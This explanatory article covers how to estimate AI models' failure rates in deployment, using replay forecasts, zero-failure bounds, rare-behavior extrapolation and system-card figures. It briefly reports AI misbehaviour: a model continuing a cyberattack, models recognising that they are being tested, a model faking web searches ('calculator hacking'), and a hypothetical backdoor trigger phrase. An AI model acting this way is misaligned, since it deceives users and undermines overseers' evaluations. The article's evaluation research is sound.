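This is much better evidence that the behavior was not specific to one run. If the scenarios are independent draws from what the pipeline can produce, the standard error for Mythos 5 is at most 4.9 points, so its average over such scenarios is probably between 50% and 70%. The target distribution is still narrow because the researchers designed the scenarios to resemble the incident. They say their results provide no evidence about how far the behavior extends beyond cybersecurity challenges.

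The new scenarios also show that one replay can be a misleading guide to an average. In UK AISI's replay of the original run, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 all frequently continued the attack. In the 100 new scenarios, they almost never attempted one. Part of the difference arises because the replay counted preparations for an attack as well as attempts. The replay also placed each model in an attack that Mythos 5 had already begun, while in the new scenarios a model had to start one itself.

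Some models may have low rates because they recognized the test. In only 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, but the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognizing a test. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might attack less often if it believed that the targets were real. More simulated scenarios of the same kind would narrow the intervals for all these models but wouldn't show how they behave when they think the situation is real.

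## Which average predicts behaviour in deployment?

Most people who use a model are not attacking it, and a company about to release one wants to know how often it will fail for those users. The target distribution is then the inputs that users will send, each weighted by how often they send it.

Before the release, the company can only forecast the model's behaviour by estimating a population average over inputs that may occur. Its test inputs may differ from those inputs in ways no interval accounts for. After the release, the inputs are on record, and an auditor who wants to know how often the model failed last month needs the fixed-set average over that month's traffic. Grading every conversation gives this average with no sampling error. If the auditor grades only a random sample, the month's log is a finite population, like the question banks discussed earlier.

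An audit of what happened can ignore the randomness in the model's answers. If 40 people got dangerous advice last month, the audit counts 40 cases, even though a rerun might have produced 35 or 45. But the randomness matters if the auditor wants to estimate the model's expected failure rate on those inputs, for instance to compare it with another model's.

Weighting by use also requires a unit, such as the message or the user, and different choices can give different but correct figures. Suppose 1,000 light users send 10 messages each in a week, and 10 heavy users send 1,000 each. The model fails on 0.1% of the light users' messages and 1% of the heavy users'. Overall, it fails on 0.55% of messages, but the average user's failure rate is only 0.11%, and about 2% of users see at least one failure during the week.

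### Sensitive conversations

According to figures OpenAI published in October 2025, 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users have conversations that indicate potential suicidal planning or intent (Çelebi, 2025, *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*). That is over a million people a week. The figure describes what users send, so it is not a failure rate. It also counts people over a week, so it can't be compared directly with a share of messages.

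OpenAI also tested its models' responses on deliberately difficult conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that an update raised the share of responses that followed OpenAI's rules from 77% to 91% for suicide-related prompts, and from 27% to 92% for psychosis-related ones.

Multiplying 9% by 1.2 million people does not show that 108,000 people a week got a bad response, because the 9% comes from hard cases. Estimating the number requires the failure rate in the conversations those people actually had. It also requires the number of responses each person received, since someone who gets fifty responses has more chances to get a bad one.

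OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) says that the update reduced undesired responses by 65% to 80%. On the hard cases, the reduction was 61% for suicide (from 23% to 9%) and 89% for psychosis (from 73% to 8%). Both reductions are outside the stated range, so the two sets of figures are apparently averages over different conversations. The technology newsletter Platformer hoped that OpenAI would publish data on whether the changes had made the harms less common, which is a question for an audit.

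### Hard cases taken from real use

A test built from real conversations is representative of deployment only if the conversations are selected at random. OpenAI builds some of its regular safety tests, which it calls Production Benchmarks, from real conversations. Its GPT-5 system card called these conversations "representative of production data", although OpenAI had designed the set to be more challenging. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says more clearly that the benchmarks represent challenging examples from production, built around cases that existing models handled badly, and that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

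OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives both kinds of average. GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content in 5.2% of the benchmark conversations for that category, and OpenAI forecast that it would do so in about 0.07% of all conversation turns. The first figure is more than 70 times the second, partly because the benchmark cases are hard and partly because most users never raise the subject.

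Hard cases might still show whether a new model is better than the old one, but choosing cases that earlier models failed favors the new model. The replays, for example, used a scenario chosen because Mythos 5 had failed in it.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared OpenAI's hard cases with a more direct forecast in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They picked random user messages from conversations with the current model, kept each conversation up to and including that message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about tools. The share of bad replies was the forecast, which they checked after the release by running the same grader on real traffic.

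The conversations came from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data. The sample excluded business accounts, API traffic, and chats with attached files, so the forecasts and the checks don't cover those uses.

The table shows forecasts for five of the categories when GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2. The researchers made these forecasts after the release but before they looked at the real rates.

| Category | Failures on hard cases, old → new model | Failures per 100,000 real turns, old → new model | Replay forecast for the new model |
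|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 | 25.1 |
| Sexual content | 3.9% → 6.7% | 88.7 → 110.2 | 92.1 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 13.2 → 11.4 | 12.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 | 1.3 |

The hard cases predicted the wrong direction of change for violent wrongdoing. For nonviolent wrongdoing, they suggested that the problem had disappeared, but the real rate had fallen by only about a seventh. Neither model failed on any hard case about extremism, yet the real rate rose more than fivefold.

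In 13 instances over three releases, hard-case results were available and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the hard cases did so in 7. Three of the hard cases' six misses were on extremism, where they predicted no change. Thirteen is a small sample, and results from the same release are not independent, but replay's advantage is large.

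Predicting the size of a rate is harder. The simplest forecast is that each rate will match the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, replay came closer than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but it was not better overall by the measure Williams and colleagues had chosen in advance. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows beforehand which categories those will be. The worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

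To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. The inputs and the model were the same as in real use, so any gap beyond chance came from the replay setup, such as tools that worked differently. This gap explained most of the largest errors. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's changed the measured rates by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Between these two neighboring releases of the same product, the change in what users sent therefore caused less error than the differences between the replay setup and the product.

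OpenAI has since improved the setup. For GPT-5.5, the median gap between replayed and real rates of disallowed content was a factor of 1.2. But the improvements changed the measurements so much that OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5. Even a successful check only compares two graded rates, so if the grader makes the same mistakes before and after release, a forecast can look accurate when both rates are wrong.

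OpenAI acknowledges that outside researchers generally cannot get private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 with much older models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and the forecasts were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. That is better than guessing, but not accurate enough to check a company's claim about a small change.

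Agents are harder to replay because they change files and use outside services, so another model has to simulate the results of their actions. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and recorded 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Representative inputs are less useful if the model can tell that they are replays. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. Excluding the tasks where either model showed such awareness gave a similar result, though a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra shows even more signs of evaluation awareness, according to the system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

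### What zero failures can rule out

Random samples of real use can also miss rare failures altogether. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from real use. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^10,000

This is 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000, so the test can't rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 million uses would produce 30,000 failures.

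Zero failures on n random inputs puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n. To show that 100 million uses would produce no more than about 10 failures, an evaluator would need 30 million random inputs without a failure. The true rate may be far below this limit, or even zero.

The inputs must be separate random draws. If an evaluator runs 100 inputs 100 times each without a failure, the model could still fail every time on 3% of inputs. The limit also holds only if the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6 in 10,000.

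Finding a kind of failure that nobody has thought of takes more data. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 sampled turns for new types of misbehavior. The formula would give a limit of 0.4 per 100,000, but they claimed only that they would probably have found any type more common than 2.9 per 100,000. Their limit was higher because they assumed their search might miss a new type until it had occurred ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new types. A type just below their limit could occur almost 2,900 times in 100 million turns.

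### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A clean test records only that the model did not fail, although it may have come much closer to failing on some inputs than on others. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this for each query as the *elicitation probability*, p, which is the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behavior. The highest p in a test tends to rise with the number of queries, and they found that this growth is often regular enough to extrapolate.

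They first convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. Extending the line to a share of 1 in n gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-riskiest query has a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing the behavior, and the riskiest has a 1 in 10⁴ chance. Moving from the top 1 in 100 queries to the top 1 in 1,000 multiplies the exponent by two thirds, from 6 to 4. A straight line implies that every further factor of ten does the same.

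| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

Running each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have produced no failures. To measure such small probabilities without sampling millions of answers, Jones and colleagues mostly used the model's word probabilities to calculate the chance that it would produce one particular harmful sentence.

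The same line can be used to forecast the chance of at least one failure when the model answers every query once:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

As with repeated attempts at one prompt, this can be high even if no single query is very risky.

The main experiments were about instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Jones and colleagues then used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, for two Claude models from 2024 and their *base models*, the versions before safety training. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings.

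Across all settings, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. Most of these large errors probably involved tiny probabilities, because the average error in the probabilities themselves was below 0.02. The forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, and forecasts that are too high are safer. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

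The method did better in a smaller, more realistic test, which sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key ingredient or step. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they were right 75% of the time about whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

All of this assumes that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution and that the line stays straight beyond the data. The second assumption holds if the highest scores behave like those of a *Gumbel distribution*, one of three possible patterns for the extremes of large samples. Jones and colleagues support it with their experimental results and an analogy to the steady improvement of models during training.

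The line may not stay straight. Suppose a secret phrase always makes a model misbehave, and 1 in 100,000 queries contains it. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query, and nobody could tell from the other queries' scores that the phrase exists. The 3/n limit is still valid, because it does not depend on how risk varies between queries, but it is too high to be much use. Jones and colleagues also never checked a forecast against the billions of queries that a popular model handles.

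### When a release changes the inputs

Replay and extrapolation both start from inputs already collected. If model B replaces model A, a replay estimates B's average score on the inputs people sent to A, but B's average in deployment depends on the inputs people send to B. The two averages can differ because releasing B changes what people send.

In this invented example, a better coding model encourages its users to attempt harder tasks.

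| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model in use | 95% | 20% | 10% | 87.5% |
| New model, replaying old tasks | 98% | 50% | 10% | 93.2% |
| New model in use | 98% | 50% | 60% | 69.2% |

The new model is better at both kinds of task, but an audit will show an 18-point fall in the success rate. Comparing the models on the same tasks shows which one is better, but anyone who has to deal with the failures needs the 69.2% figure, which nobody could have predicted from the old log.

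Attackers change their inputs in a more damaging way, because they look for whatever makes the model fail. Suppose 90% of attacks on the old model use a trick that works 10% of the time, and the rest use one that works 1% of the time. On the new model, the first trick never works, but the second works 5% of the time. Replaying the old attacks gives a success rate of 0.5%. Once all attackers switch to the second trick, the rate is 5%, ten times the forecast. Replaying more old attacks would make the 0.5% estimate more precise, but it wouldn't account for the switch. Red teaming the new model is a better way to discover the second trick, although the success rate it measures depends on the testers.

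New features bring inputs that are not in existing logs. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that replay works when a model's capabilities change suddenly. For its GPT-Live voice models, OpenAI wrote synthetic prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech, partly to cover situations that are rare or hard to sample. It says the resulting scores do not show how safe the models are across all production traffic.

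The way people use a model changes over time, even when no new feature is added. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, though OpenAI was also changing the models' instructions at the time. They suggest replaying only the most recent conversations, which should resemble the next month's traffic more closely but may miss seasonal patterns, such as the start of the school year.

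A replayed conversation also contains the old model's earlier replies. If the new model would have refused the first request, the user might never have sent the fifth message. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement in early tests, so the old replies may matter little in ordinary chats, though they could matter more in long tasks, where each action affects the next.

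A company can collect inputs meant for the new model by first releasing it to a small group. Jones and colleagues point out that this only partly solves the problem, because inputs keep changing afterward. Attackers in particular need time to find out what works, so a low failure rate in the first week is weak evidence that the rate will still be low in the tenth.
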